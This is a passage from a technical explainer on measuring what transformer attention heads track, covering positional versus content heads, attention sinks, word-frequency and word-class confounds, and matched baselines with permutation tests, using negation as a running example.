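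In 310 sentences, they then placed a nearly meaningless phrase between the cue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head (3,2) now attended mainly to "of", the word directly before the noun, while head (3,1) kept attending to the cue, "friendly".

**Changing the part of speech.** In 360 further sentences, the cue was either a verb, as in "He polished the case", or a noun that settled the meaning of an ambiguous verb, as in "The glass was broken". The heads that attended to the verbs were almost entirely different from those that attended to the nouns. Most of these heads were in layer 6. They did not include (3,1) or (3,2), although (3,1) may have attended to the nouns for a while early in training.

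The first two tests disagree about head (3,2), and the inserted-phrase test is the better evidence. Subtraction works only if a positional head attends to the previous token about equally from every query token. Suppose a head gives the previous token 0.80 of its attention when the query is a noun, but 0.50 on average. Subtraction then leaves 0.30, whether or not the previous token is relevant to the noun's meaning. The inserted-phrase test doesn't depend on this assumption, because the phrase separates the cue from the position the head prefers.

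This doesn't show what (3,1) is tracking, however. The head might attend to the nearest adjective, and "sort of" doesn't contain one. Rivière and Trott also leave open whether the heads they found respond to ambiguity. A head that attends from "lamb" to "marinated" might also attend to it from "pork", which has only one meaning.

The change in part of speech is harder to interpret because it also changes the cue's position. In "polished the case", the cue is two places before the noun. A head that fails this test may depend on position, part of speech or both, while a head that passes doesn't depend heavily on either.

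In the larger model, Pythia-410M, 11 heads passed the subtraction test. Several heads, including some in layer 1 and some in much later layers, kept attending to the cue when a phrase came between it and the noun. Four heads stood out for attending to the cue whatever its part of speech, although they seemed to prefer some parts of speech to others. Head (1,14) is the only one that Rivière and Trott name in all three tests.

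| Test | (3,2) in Pythia-14M | (3,1) in Pythia-14M | (1,14) in Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the cue than to previous tokens in general | Yes | Earlier in training | Yes |
| Attention after an inserted phrase | Moves to "of" | Stays on the cue | Stays on the cue |
| Attention to cues of other parts of speech | No | Possibly to nouns, early in training | Yes |

Rivière and Trott suggest that a larger model has more room for abstract functions. This is plausible, but they tested only two models this way, and the larger one has 16 times as many heads, so a search has more chances to find one that passes every test. They also looked at nine training runs of Pythia-14M with different random seeds. The head with the most attention to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. They tested these runs only on the original sentences, so it is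 unclear how often such a head follows position.

An equivalent test for negation uses a sentence such as "The lawyer did not in fact sign the contract ." From "sign", a previous-token head moves its weight to "fact", while a head that tracks negation keeps much of its weight on "not".

### Separating position from content

Many heads respond to both position and content, and an inserted phrase shows only which of the two is stronger in a given sentence. To measure each, a researcher can try to split the score for key token j into a part that depends on its position, a_j, and a part that depends on its content, b_j. The softmax turns the sum into a product:

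weight on j = K_j · c_j / (K₁ · c₁ + K₂ · c₂ + … + Kₙ · cₙ)

Here c_j = exp(b_j) measures how strongly the content attracts the head, and

K_j = exp(a_j) / [exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … + exp(aₙ)]

The values K₁ to Kₙ form the head's positional kernel, the attention weights it would give if every token had the same content. If the head has no positional preference, each value is 1/n, so the uniform baseline is correct. For other heads, K_j should replace 1/n as the baseline.

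Take the weight of 0.45 from "sign" to "not", with an odds ratio of 7.4 against uniform attention. Suppose the head's kernel gives 0.25 to the previous token, and all words other than "not" have equally attractive content. The odds ratio then splits into two factors:

- position: (0.25 / 0.75) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 3.0
- content: (0.45 / 0.55) / (0.25 / 0.75) = 2.45

The product of the position and content factors is 7.4. This head favours "not" by a factor of only about 2.5, and the rest of its apparent preference comes from the word's position. If the kernel assigned 0.45 to the previous token, the content factor would be exactly 1.

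An inserted phrase can make a real preference hard to see. With the same numbers, if the phrase moved "not" to a place where the kernel is only 0.05, the weight on "not" would drop from 0.45 to 0.11, although the head would still favour the word's content by a factor of 2.45. The test shows only that position outweighs any such preference in head (3,2), so the head might still have a weak one for informative words.

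How well the split works depends on how a model encodes position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start, so the two parts are nearly separate in the first layer. In later layers, a researcher can estimate the kernel by averaging the key vectors at each position over several hundred texts, which largely cancels out differences in content. In the smallest GPT-2 model, some kernels concentrate on the last few tokens, some decline slowly with distance and some are almost flat. The estimate should leave out the first few tokens, because the first one is often an attention sink.

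Most current models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions. The effect of position on the score then depends on the vectors' contents, so a head may not have a single kernel that holds for every token.

Multi-head latent attention comes closer to separating content from position by design, because the two reach the heads by different routes. In the model from *Through the Bottleneck*, simple classifiers could identify entities from the compressed vector almost as well as from the model's full internal state. They were right only 13% to 22% of the time when predicting which of 16 position ranges a token was in, compared with 6% for guessing. The previous-token heads in this model must therefore get most of their positional information from its separate rotary component.

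### Testing a head by swapping tokens

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines positional and symbolic behaviour without requiring a kernel. A head acts positionally on an input if its scores stay at the same positions when the key tokens change places, and symbolically if the scores move with the tokens.

A head can be both positional and symbolic only if its attention is uniform. Let s(x, j) be the score of token x at position j, and suppose the input has x at position j and y at position k. If the head is positional, the score doesn't depend on the token, so s(x, j) = s(y, j). If it is also symbolic, the score doesn't depend on the position, so s(y, j) = s(y, k). Together these give s(x, j) = s(y, k), so all key tokens have the same score and the softmax gives them equal weights. Urrutia and colleagues also prove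 an approximate version, in which a head that is nearly positional and nearly symbolic must have scores that vary little.

For real models, they swap two blocks of text and compare the attention weights before and after. Suppose the two places have weights of 0.45 and 0.10 before the swap. If the weights are still 0.45 and 0.10 afterwards, the head acted positionally. If they are 0.10 and 0.45, it acted symbolically. Two scores measure how close the result is to each pattern, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two pairs of weights are in the same proportion.

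The two scores have to be read together. The symbolic score for this swap is 0.42 even when the weights don't move, because both pairs contain only positive numbers. If the weights had been 0.10 and 0.08, the score would have been 0.98. A high symbolic score can therefore mean that the head attends almost evenly to the two places.

Swapping words in an ordinary sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, as in "The lawyer did contract sign the not." Urrutia and colleagues avoided this by using lists of 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one of the people. In a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, heads in early layers tended to act positionally and those in later layers symbolically. The balance also depended on which statement contained the answer. Symbolic behaviour was more common when the answer was in the first statement, and positional behaviour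 gradually became more common as the answer moved towards the last. A head that follows position in one set of sentences may therefore not do so in another.

### What a positional head can still do

A positional head can still be useful for negation. When a previous-token head attends from "sign", it adds 0.45 times the value vector of "not" to its output, regardless of why it attends there. In "The lawyer did indeed sign the contract .", it adds the value vector of "indeed" instead. If the value vector of "not" carries information about negation, later layers can use the difference. The head doesn't need to detect "not", because English grammar usually puts the word in the position the head already attends to.

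Positional heads seem to matter for model performance. In Voita and colleagues' translation models, they were largely the same heads that contributed most to the output. As the researchers removed more heads, some of the remaining positional heads also began to track grammatical relations. In Pythia-14M, disabling head (3,2) made the model worse at telling word meanings apart, even though that head's attention follows position.

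Some tasks require positional heads. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained small 12-layer models, with one head per layer, on two kinds of puzzle. In one, a number indicated how many places to go back in the sequence, and in the other, a letter indicated which earlier letter to find. The models reached their best accuracy only once their heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter puzzle needed only symbolic heads, but the number puzzle needed both kinds. Urrutia and colleagues also proved that a purely symbolic head cannot go back a given number of places.

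Their positional solution was fragile, though. On the letter puzzle, the trained model stayed above 90% accuracy on sequences up to 53 times as long as those in training. On the number puzzle, accuracy collapsed almost as soon as the sequences got longer. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar gap on one-step versions of the puzzles when they answered without reasoning first. With 100 symbols, all three were right less than 10% of the time on numbers and more than 65% on letters. These results probably have little bearing on a previous-token head, which always goes back one place and doesn't have to work out how far.

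For negation, the more relevant limit is that the negating word comes right before the verb only in some sentences. In "No lawyer signed the contract .", a previous-token head attends from "signed" to "lawyer", not to "No". In "The lawyer did not in fact sign the contract .", it attends from "sign" to "fact", not to "not". A researcher who had called it a negation head would be wrong about both sentences, while the previous-token description correctly predicts both results, as well as the head's high score when "not" comes right before the verb.

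## When punctuation, special tokens or word frequency explain the score

Moving "not" to another place in the sentence shows whether a head follows position. If the head still attends to "not", the cause could be negation, or it could be that "not" is a short, common function word. Many heads also give a great deal of weight to full stops, commas and special tokens, which leaves less for "not". As a result, a head's score can be well above 1/n when negation has no effect, or near 1/n when it does.

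### Why heads attend to tokens with little information

The attention weights from a query token have to add up to one, even if the sentence contains nothing the head responds to. Lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the softmax weights. But an attention sink, which has a fairly high score and a small value vector, can absorb the weight without adding much to the output.

Suppose the start marker always has a score of 4, and the other nine tokens normally have a score of 0. The head is then idle, with 0.86 of its attention on the marker. If one of the nine tokens is "not", with a score of 6, the head becomes active, giving "not" 0.87 of the attention and the marker only 0.12.

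Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, reviewed more than 200 studies and found sinks in models that handle text, images or both. In encoders such as BERT, the sinks are mostly special tokens. In causal models, the usual sink is the first token, which every later token can attend to, but full stops, line breaks and words with little meaning can also be sinks. Attention usually concentrates on sinks mildly in the first layers and much more strongly in the middle and deep ones. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention, and 83% in one layer.

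Clark and colleagues described this behaviour in BERT in 2019, before it had a name. Heads in early layers often attend to the start marker [CLS], those in middle layers to the separator [SEP], and those in deep layers to full stops and commas. Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT might treat these tokens differently because [CLS] and [SEP] occur in every input and are never masked in training, and because full stops and commas are the most common tokens after "the".

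They also found evidence against the idea that [SEP] collects information about the whole text for other heads to use. If it did, it should attend broadly when it is the query token, but more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP]. They then estimated how much a small change in attention to [SEP] would affect BERT's predictions. The effect was very small from layer 5 on, where [SEP] starts to receive a lot of attention, which supports the view that the heads are idle when they attend to it. The direct-object head also fits this view, since its words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

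The sum-to-one rule may not be the whole cause. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) attributes sinks to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, whereas later tokens receive averages over several tokens, which vary less. The first token's vector therefore stands out, and later parts of the model amplify the difference. Sinks became much weaker when the researchers replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which calculates each weight separately. This result fits both explanations, because a sigmoid also removes the sum-to-one rule. The causal mask also can't explain the sinks in BERT, which doesn't have one.

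Sinks are not always inert. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the value vectors of sinks in Llama-8B tend to point away from those of ordinary tokens. A sink can therefore cancel some of the small contributions that a nearly idle head would otherwise add. Setting the sink's value vector to zero moved the outputs of these heads towards the direction of ordinary tokens. Sinks still contribute little information, but removing one can change what the head does.

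### How a sink hides a preference

A large sink lowers every other token's ratio to uniform. Suppose the attention from "sign" is 0.70 to the start marker, 0.09 to "not" and 0.21 to the other eight tokens combined. Uniform attention over these ten tokens would be 0.10 each, so the ratio for "not" is 0.9, even though "not" gets more than three times the average of those eight tokens.

The sink also limits how high the ratio can go. If it takes a share s of the attention, a single feature token can get at most 1 − s, so its ratio cannot exceed

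n(1 − s)

In the example, the score cannot exceed 3, even if the head puts all its remaining weight on "not". If the sink takes 83% of the attention, as in the layer mentioned above, the limit in a ten-token sentence is 1.7. A threshold of 3 would then exclude every such head, however selective it was among the ordinary words.

The usual correction, as described earlier, is to leave out the sink and rescale the other weights. "Not" then has 0.09/0.30 = 0.30 of the attention. The uniform baseline for the nine remaining tokens is 0.11, so the ratio is 2.7. In general, leaving out m sink tokens with a combined share of s multiplies the ratio by

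(n − m) / [n(1 − s)]

In the example, this is 9/(10 × 0.30) = 3.

Rescaling gives exactly the weights the head would produce if the query token could not attend to the sink. *WISH* (2026) shows this for blocking image tokens in a model that takes images and text. Each remaining token keeps the exponential of its score, and only the softmax denominator gets smaller, so the remaining weights all grow by the same factor and keep their ratios. This holds for one head with fixed scores. Blocking the sink throughout a model would also change the vectors that later layers receive, and therefore their scores.

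Studies that look only at the largest weight don't need to rescale the remaining weights, because leaving out the sink doesn't change which of the other tokens has the largest weight. Voita and colleagues ignored the end-of-sentence token in this way when they scored syntactic heads, because it isn't a real token. Clark and colleagues ignored [CLS] and [SEP] and report that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads.

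Another correction keeps the sink but resets its weight to the even share, 1/n, and rescales the other weights to fill what remains. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) does this for the first few tokens when deciding how much each token of a response should count in training. In the example, the start marker would get 0.10 and the other nine tokens 0.90 in total. "Not" would get 0.27, and dividing that by the even share of 0.10 again gives 2.7. The two methods always give the same ratio, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

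### Which tokens to leave out

Su and colleagues describe a rule that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all query tokens is more than τ times the average. Each query token gives out a total of 1, so without padding the average is exactly 1, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. They cite 1,000 as an example value for τ, which means that no text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can contain a sink. The effect of the 0.3 threshold that Gu and colleagues use also depends on text length, as described earlier.

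For single sentences, it is safer to decide which types of token to exclude before looking at the weights. The start and end markers are obvious candidates, and a second calculation can also exclude punctuation. Excluding whichever token has the largest weight would be circular, because in a real negation head that token may be "not".

In a causal model, the first token can score well above the uniform baseline because of its position alone. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that the first token of a sentence received 57% of attention in the smallest GPT-2 model, averaged over its heads. Suppose the input to such a model is "No lawyer signed the contract ." without a start marker. "No" is both the negation and the likely sink. The full stop can attend to six tokens, so a weight of 0.57 on "No" is 3.4 times the uniform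 baseline, even if the head would give any first word the same weight. Leaving out the first token would also exclude the negation from the analysis. Putting a start marker or a neutral sentence in front avoids the problem, since "No" is no longer first.

Heads can also be idle without a shared sink. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) found that trained transformers often have heads in which tokens attend mainly to themselves. Such a head gives "not" a high weight whenever "not" is the query token, and an average over all query tokens includes that weight. Excluding each token's attention to itself solves this, although such attention is not always idle. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes a first-layer head that attends mostly to the query token because attention scores between identical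 tokens are very high.

Some recent models don't need an ordinary token as an attention sink. According to Su and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS has a learned attention bias that absorbs surplus attention, while Qwen3-Next has gates that can reduce a head's output. The bias adds a term to the softmax denominator that belongs to no token, so the weights on the real tokens add up to less than one and their average is below 1/n. If the extra term takes 0.40, the correct baseline for ten tokens is 0.06. With a gate, the weights still add up to one, but they no longer show how much the head contributes.

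### When almost no weight remains

Rescaling becomes unreliable when the sink takes nearly all the attention. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.996, "not" has 0.0006, and eight other tokens have 0.000425 each. The rescaled ratio for "not" is 1.35. If the software rounds the weights to three decimals, "not" becomes 0.001 and the other eight become 0, so the ratio rises to 9.

An average of rescaled ratios can be misleading even when the weights are exact. The table shows a head in two ten-token sentences, each with one sink.

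| | Weight on the sink | Weight on "not" | Share of the remaining weight | Ratio without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Sentence B | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 7.2 |

The average ratio is about 4, which would pass most thresholds. But nearly all of the excess comes from sentence B, where the head put only 1% of its attention on ordinary tokens. In sentence A, where the head was active, it gave "not" no extra attention.

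One solution is to exclude query tokens that attend almost entirely to the first token. When Vig and Belinkov measured how widely GPT-2's heads spread their attention, they excluded query tokens with more than 90% of their attention on the first token. For the remaining query tokens, they left out the first token and rescaled the attention to the others. This rule can exclude most of a head's query tokens, since the first token received over 97% of attention in some heads. Studies that use it should therefore report how many query tokens were left for each head.

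Another solution is to add up the weights over all sentences before dividing. In the table, "not" has 0.088 of the total remaining weight of 0.81. That is a share of 0.109, or 0.98 times the even share of 1/9. Sentence B has little influence on this result because little of its weight remains. If the sentences differ in length, their even shares also have to be averaged in proportion to their remaining weights. Vig and Belinkov used this kind of total for their results on parts of speech.

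It also helps to report the remaining weight itself. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that if the sink's value vector is close to zero, a head's output is approximately

(1 − s) × (average of the other value vectors, using the rescaled weights)

The rescaled ratio describes which tokens the head favours, and 1 − s, the share of attention outside the sink, describes how strongly their information enters the output. Two heads can both have a ratio of 2.7 for "not" while one places 30% of its attention outside the sink and the other 1%.

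Heads with very large sinks often matter little to the model. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) disabled the heads of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models one at a time. Removing a head that attended mostly to the start marker hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They then removed the heads with the largest sinks all at once. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. At 25%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, so the heads did have some use.

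These results don't rule out that a head with a large sink is a negation head. A head that responds only to negation would be idle on most text, so removing it might hardly affect an average over thousands of questions. Its 1 − s should be clearly higher in sentences with "not" than in similar sentences without it.

### Features that coincide with punctuation

Punctuation can also make a head pass a test it should fail. Suppose a head in an encoder always puts 0.40 of its attention on the mark that ends the sentence. A researcher looking for question heads might choose the question mark as the feature token. "Did the lawyer sign the contract ?" has 9 tokens including its markers, so the ratio is 0.40/0.11 = 3.6. But the head would also put 0.40 on the full stop in the sentence about the lawyer, for a ratio of 4.0, so it can't be a question head. The same problem arises with clause boundaries,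 which often have a comma, and with quotations and lists.

Punctuation can also affect the scores for negation. BERT's tokenizer splits "didn't" into "didn", an apostrophe and "t". If all three count as feature tokens, a head that attends to punctuation could seem to attend to the negation in "The lawyer didn't sign the contract ." but not in the version with "did not". Analysing the two forms separately would reveal this.

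The effect can be large in recurrent classifiers, an older type of model that reads a text one word at a time and then uses a single set of attention weights to combine the results. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) added up the attention these models gave to each part of speech in several test sets. The table compares the figures for punctuation in Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews and pairs of Quora questions.

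| Dataset | Punctuation's share of tokens | Punctuation's share of attention | Attention share divided by token share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 11.0% | 28.6% | 2.6 |
| Amazon | 10.5% | 34.0% | 3.2 |
| Quora question pairs | 11.6% | 23.0% | 2.0 |

The comparison isn't exact, because each text has the same total attention but longer texts contribute more tokens. If short reviews contain relatively more punctuation, uniform attention would give punctuation a share of attention somewhat larger than its share of tokens. This effect is unlikely to account for a factor of 2 or 3.

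Mohankumar and colleagues attribute attention to punctuation to similarity between a model's vectors, rather than to sinks. In a recurrent model, the vector at each word can summarise everything read so far, so the vectors within a text resemble each other. On Yelp, their average cosine similarity to their mean was 0.53, compared with 0.14 for random directions. It therefore matters little which position gets the attention, and shuffling the weights hardly changed the predictions. When they trained a model to keep its vectors distinct, the similarity fell to 0.06 and punctuation received much less attention, while accuracy on Yelp barely changed (from 95.6% to 95.4%).

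A transformer can also store a summary of the preceding text at a full stop. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that punctuation marks often gather the sentiment of the text before them. Attention to a full stop may therefore be idle, or it may pass on information about the whole sentence, including its negation, and we can't tell which from the attention weight alone.

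Even a token that acts as a sink can be part of a calculation. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a causal model, predicts where lines end in fixed-width text. Several first-layer heads attend to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then shift to the words. One switches after about four tokens, and others at different points, so the share of attention on the line break indicates how far along the line the text is. Excluding the line break as a sink would remove the main evidence of what these heads do.

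### Weighing attention by the length of the vectors

Choosing sinks by type doesn't show whether attention to them really adds little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a more direct measure. After a head has weighted the value vectors, an output matrix translates the result into the form that the rest of the model uses. If f(x) is the vector after this translation and α is the weight, a token's contribution is αf(x), and its size is

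‖αf(x)‖ = α‖f(x)‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector.

In the example with a weight of 0.70 on the start marker, suppose the marker's vector has a length of 0.2, the vector for "not" has a length of 2, and the others have a length of 1. Multiplying weight by length, the marker contributes 0.14, "not" contributes 0.18, and the other eight tokens together contribute 0.21. These contributions don't add up to one, so the baseline has to be their average over the ten tokens, 0.053. The contribution of "not" is 3.4 times this baseline, although its attention weight was only 0.9 times the uniform baseline.

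Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, using the same Wikipedia texts as Clark and colleagues. Special tokens and punctuation again had large weights, but their contributions were generally small. For [SEP], weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. This is good evidence that attention to [SEP] mostly has little effect, but the evidence for commas and full stops is weaker.

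Word frequency also affected vector length. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from the most to the least common in BERT's training data. The rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight, when averaged over all heads. They conclude that BERT limits the influence of common words by shortening their vectors rather than by attending to them less.

That conclusion depends partly on the special tokens and punctuation, which are common and receive a lot of attention. Without them, the correlation between rank and weight rises to 0.28, which means rarer words tend to get somewhat more attention, and the correlation with length is 0.69. So even in an average over all of BERT's heads, a common word such as "not" is likely to get a little less attention than a rarer one.

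Vector length therefore corrects for sinks but introduces its own bias. If "not" has a short vector because it is common, a head could attend to it strongly and still get a low score. Length also ignores direction, even though a long vector that points the same way for every word carries no information about negation. A later section describes scores based on a head's output, which can take direction into account.

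### Rare words and common words

Some heads' attention depends strongly on word frequency. In the translation models of Voita and colleagues, the rare-word head was by far the most important head in the first layer, according to a method that traces a model's output back to its components. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head's largest weight fell on the rarest token in 66% of sentences and on one of the two rarest in 83%, counting only sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most common. In models trained on longer, more formal sentences, its largest weight fell on one of the two rarest tokens more than half the time.

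A head that usually attends to the rarest token would do well in a test for personal names. Suppose each sentence has eight tokens and the name is the rarest token in 80% of sentences. A head that picks the rarest token 66% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random, would pick the name in 54% of sentences. Random choice would pick it in 12.5%, so the head scores 4.3 times chance without responding to names at all.

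Rarity may also explain a head's high score on technical terms and on many emotion words. "Devastated" and "elated", for example, are much rarer than most of the words around them. One way to check is to test the head on common emotion words, such as "happy" and "sad", and on rare words with no emotional content, such as "laminated". If the head attends to "elated" and "laminated" but not to "happy", rarity is the better explanation.

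Stoehr and colleagues found a similar head in GPT-Neo, a causal model with 125 million parameters, while looking for the parts of the model that help it recite passages from its training data. For thousands of passages, they ranked the 50 opening tokens by corpus frequency and added up each head's attention to each rank. In head 2 of layer 1, attention had a correlation of −0.97 with frequency. This figure comes from totals over many passages, which remove most of the variation between individual words, so it doesn't show that frequency almost completely determines the attention to a single token.

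Nine of the twelve heads in the same layer (heads 3 to 11) showed the opposite tendency. They attended more to common tokens such as punctuation marks and stop words, which are very frequent function words, including "not". A test for rare technical terms could therefore pick out one head in this layer, and a test for "not" could pick out several of the others, even if neither technical meaning nor negation affected attention.

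Rarity is a more likely explanation for a high score in an early layer than in a late one. The rare-word heads that Voita and Stoehr and their colleagues found are in the earliest layers, and the evidence for them concerns where they attend. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites, found no special attention routes for rare tokens in Pythia and GPT-2. It compared rare tokens with common ones of similar length, word class and position, a kind of matching the next section discusses. It disabled heads in layers 20 to 30 and measured the effect on neurons that respond to rare tokens. This result is compatible with the rare-word heads because it concerns later layers and a different measurement.

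Commonness is a weaker confound than rarity, because a sentence has only one rarest token but many common ones. In the sentence about the lawyer, five of the ten tokens ("The", "did", "not", "the" and the full stop) are very common. If a head gives each of these four times the weight it gives each of the other five, "not" receives 0.16 of the attention, which is 1.6 times the uniform baseline. Even if the head ignored the other five tokens, the ratio would only reach 2.

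A preference for common tokens can still combine with position to push a head over a threshold that neither would reach alone. Suppose the head from the previous section, whose positional kernel gives 0.25 to the previous token, also favours common tokens by a factor of four. The ratio for "not" is 2.5 from position alone and 1.6 from commonness alone. Together they give "not" a weight of 0.36 and a ratio of 3.6, so the head would pass a threshold of 3 even though neither preference concerns negation. Inserting a phrase would lower the score, but a researcher might then attribute the whole effect to position.

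### Word class and token length

Heads also differ in the parts of speech they attend to. Vig and Belinkov measured this in the smallest GPT-2 model with 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, leaving out attention to the first token. One head in layer 9 gave nouns 43% of its attention, compared with an average of 21% over all heads. Thirteen of the 16 parts of speech received more than twice their average share from at least one head.

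The 21% is an average over heads, not the share of nouns in the text. If nouns made up 30% of the tokens, the top head's ratio to uniform would be about 1.4 instead of 2. The comparison shows that this head differs from the others, but not how strongly its attention is skewed towards nouns over other words.

A head that favours a whole word class can seem to favour a narrower feature within it. If a head gives every noun twice the even share of attention, that includes "lawyer", so the head could seem to track professions. Comparing "lawyer" with "contract" would show that it doesn't distinguish them. Emotion words are often adjectives, so a test that compares them with all other tokens may find a head that favours adjectives in general. The natural comparison for "not" is with other adverbs and function words.

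The parts of speech that attract attention also change with depth. In GPT-2, the five heads with the strongest focus on proper nouns were all in the last three layers, while the five with the strongest focus on determiners, such as "the", were all in the first four. Negation words also received more attention in the lower layers. Many heads in the first layers attend by position, so some of the attention to negation there may be unrelated to the word's meaning.

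Token length is a less familiar factor. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the first-layer heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku count characters attend more to longer tokens. This makes sense for heads that estimate line length. The average token has about 4.5 characters, so such a head would tend to give "not" less than an even share of attention and a long name or technical term more. Very long words don't always get more attention, because the tokenizer may split them into several short tokens.

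Length, rarity and word class often go together. "Contract" is longer and rarer than "the", and it is also a noun, so a head that attends more to it could be responding to any of the three. Replacing it with "deed" keeps the word class and the legal meaning but makes the token much shorter. If the attention stays high, length isn't the reason. This swap doesn't rule out rarity or word class, because "deed" is also an uncommon noun.

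## Building a baseline that matches the feature tokens

Position, punctuation, word frequency and word class can all affect how much attention "not" receives, and a 1/n baseline doesn't account for any of them. A matched baseline compares "not" with a token that resembles it in these respects but doesn't express negation, rather than with the average token.

In the negation example, the head gives 0.45 of its attention from "sign" to "not". Suppose a researcher runs the same head on sentences without negation and finds that it gives an average of 0.40 to the word directly before the verb. All numbers in this example are invented. The table compares the 0.45 with both baselines.

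| Measure | Against 1/n (0.10) | Against the matched baseline (0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Odds ratio | 7.4 | 1.2 |

The ratio to uniform is the product of two factors:

0.45 / 0.10 = (0.40 / 0.10) × (0.45 / 0.40) = 4.0 × 1.125

The factor of 4 comes from the word's place before the verb, which leaves at most a factor of 1.1 for negation.

Thresholds set for a 1/n baseline don't carry over to a matched ratio. No weight can exceed 1, so with a baseline of 0.40 the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, and no head could reach a threshold of 3. A head that gave "not" a weight of 0.95 would have a matched ratio of 2.4 but an odds ratio of 28.5, so the odds ratio is the better measure when the baseline is high.

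### Matched comparison tokens

The most direct method needs a corpus with word classes and word frequencies. For each "not", the researcher records its offset from the query token, its word class, its frequency and the length of the sentence, then searches sentences without negation for tokens that match on all four. For example, in "The bank will also raise the fee .", "also" is an adverb directly before a verb, and the sentence has ten tokens, counting its markers. The average attention weight on such tokens is the matched baseline.

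The query tokens should match too, because a head may attend to the previous token from verbs but not from nouns. The comparison tokens should come from other sentences, because only one word stands directly before "sign" and the other words in that sentence share a fixed total of attention weight with "not". The comparison group must also exclude "never", "hardly" and other negative words.

Matching on position alone can give the wrong baseline. When Rivière and Trott inserted phrases such as "sort of" before the noun, several heads in Pythia-14M attended strongly to the last word of the phrase, though they had attended little to the original cue, such as "friendly", in the same position. The last word was usually a common preposition, so Rivière and Trott suggest these heads may respond to word frequency. For such a head, "of" would be a poor comparison for "friendly".

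Published comparisons often match on only one or two properties. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) measures attention from a verb to the noun it should agree with and to another noun that could mislead the model, but the two nouns differ in position. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) controls for token count by keeping only words that the tokenizer splits into exactly two tokens. The results stayed the same, so token count did not explain them. This restriction matches token count exactly, but the check covers only two-token words.

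The two groups also need the same mix of properties. Suppose a head gives an attention weight of 0.40 to any word directly before a verb and 0.05 to any other word. If "not" stands before the verb in 80% of cases, its average weight is 0.33. If the comparison adverbs do so in only 40% of cases, their average is 0.19, and "not" appears to get 1.7 times as much attention. Averaging each position separately, then combining the averages in the proportions found for "not", brings the ratio to 1.

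*Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a different mix of token types can even reverse a result for whole layers. The researchers disturbed the early or late layers of language models and measured how much worse the models predicted tokens in maths solutions and in Wikipedia articles. In all five models tested, disturbing the early layers seemed to do more harm on maths than on Wikipedia, relative to disturbing the late ones. But the maths solutions contained many more separate space tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the measure of this difference in harm was +0.025 overall but −0.025 without the spaces. It was +0.518 for spaces alone and negative for each of the other four token types.

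Giving both texts the same mix of tokens also reversed the sign in two of the three models that Li and colleagues examined in detail. In the third, the effect for spaces was so large that the total stayed positive even when spaces made up only 2.7% of the tokens. The result for each group is therefore worth reporting alongside the matched average. The agreement among the five models did not rule out an effect of token mix, because the texts differed in the same way for all of them.

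### Shuffling labels within groups

A permutation test can show whether the difference between "not" and its comparison tokens is larger than chance would produce. It needs the attention weights, a label for each token (negation or not) and the groups used for matching. The researcher then takes these steps:

1. Calculate the average weight on the tokens labelled as negation.
2. Shuffle the labels within each group of tokens that share an offset, word class and frequency range, so that each group keeps its number of negation labels.
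3. Recalculate the average, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled average is at least as high as the real one.

Suppose one group contains six words that each come directly before a verb. Three are "not", with weights of 0.46, 0.45 and 0.44, and three are other adverbs, with weights of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39. There are 20 ways to assign the three "not" labels to six words, and only the real assignment gives "not" an average weight as high as 0.45, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Shuffling the labels over all tokens in the sentences would instead give averages near 0.10, so the head would seem far above chance because of position alone.

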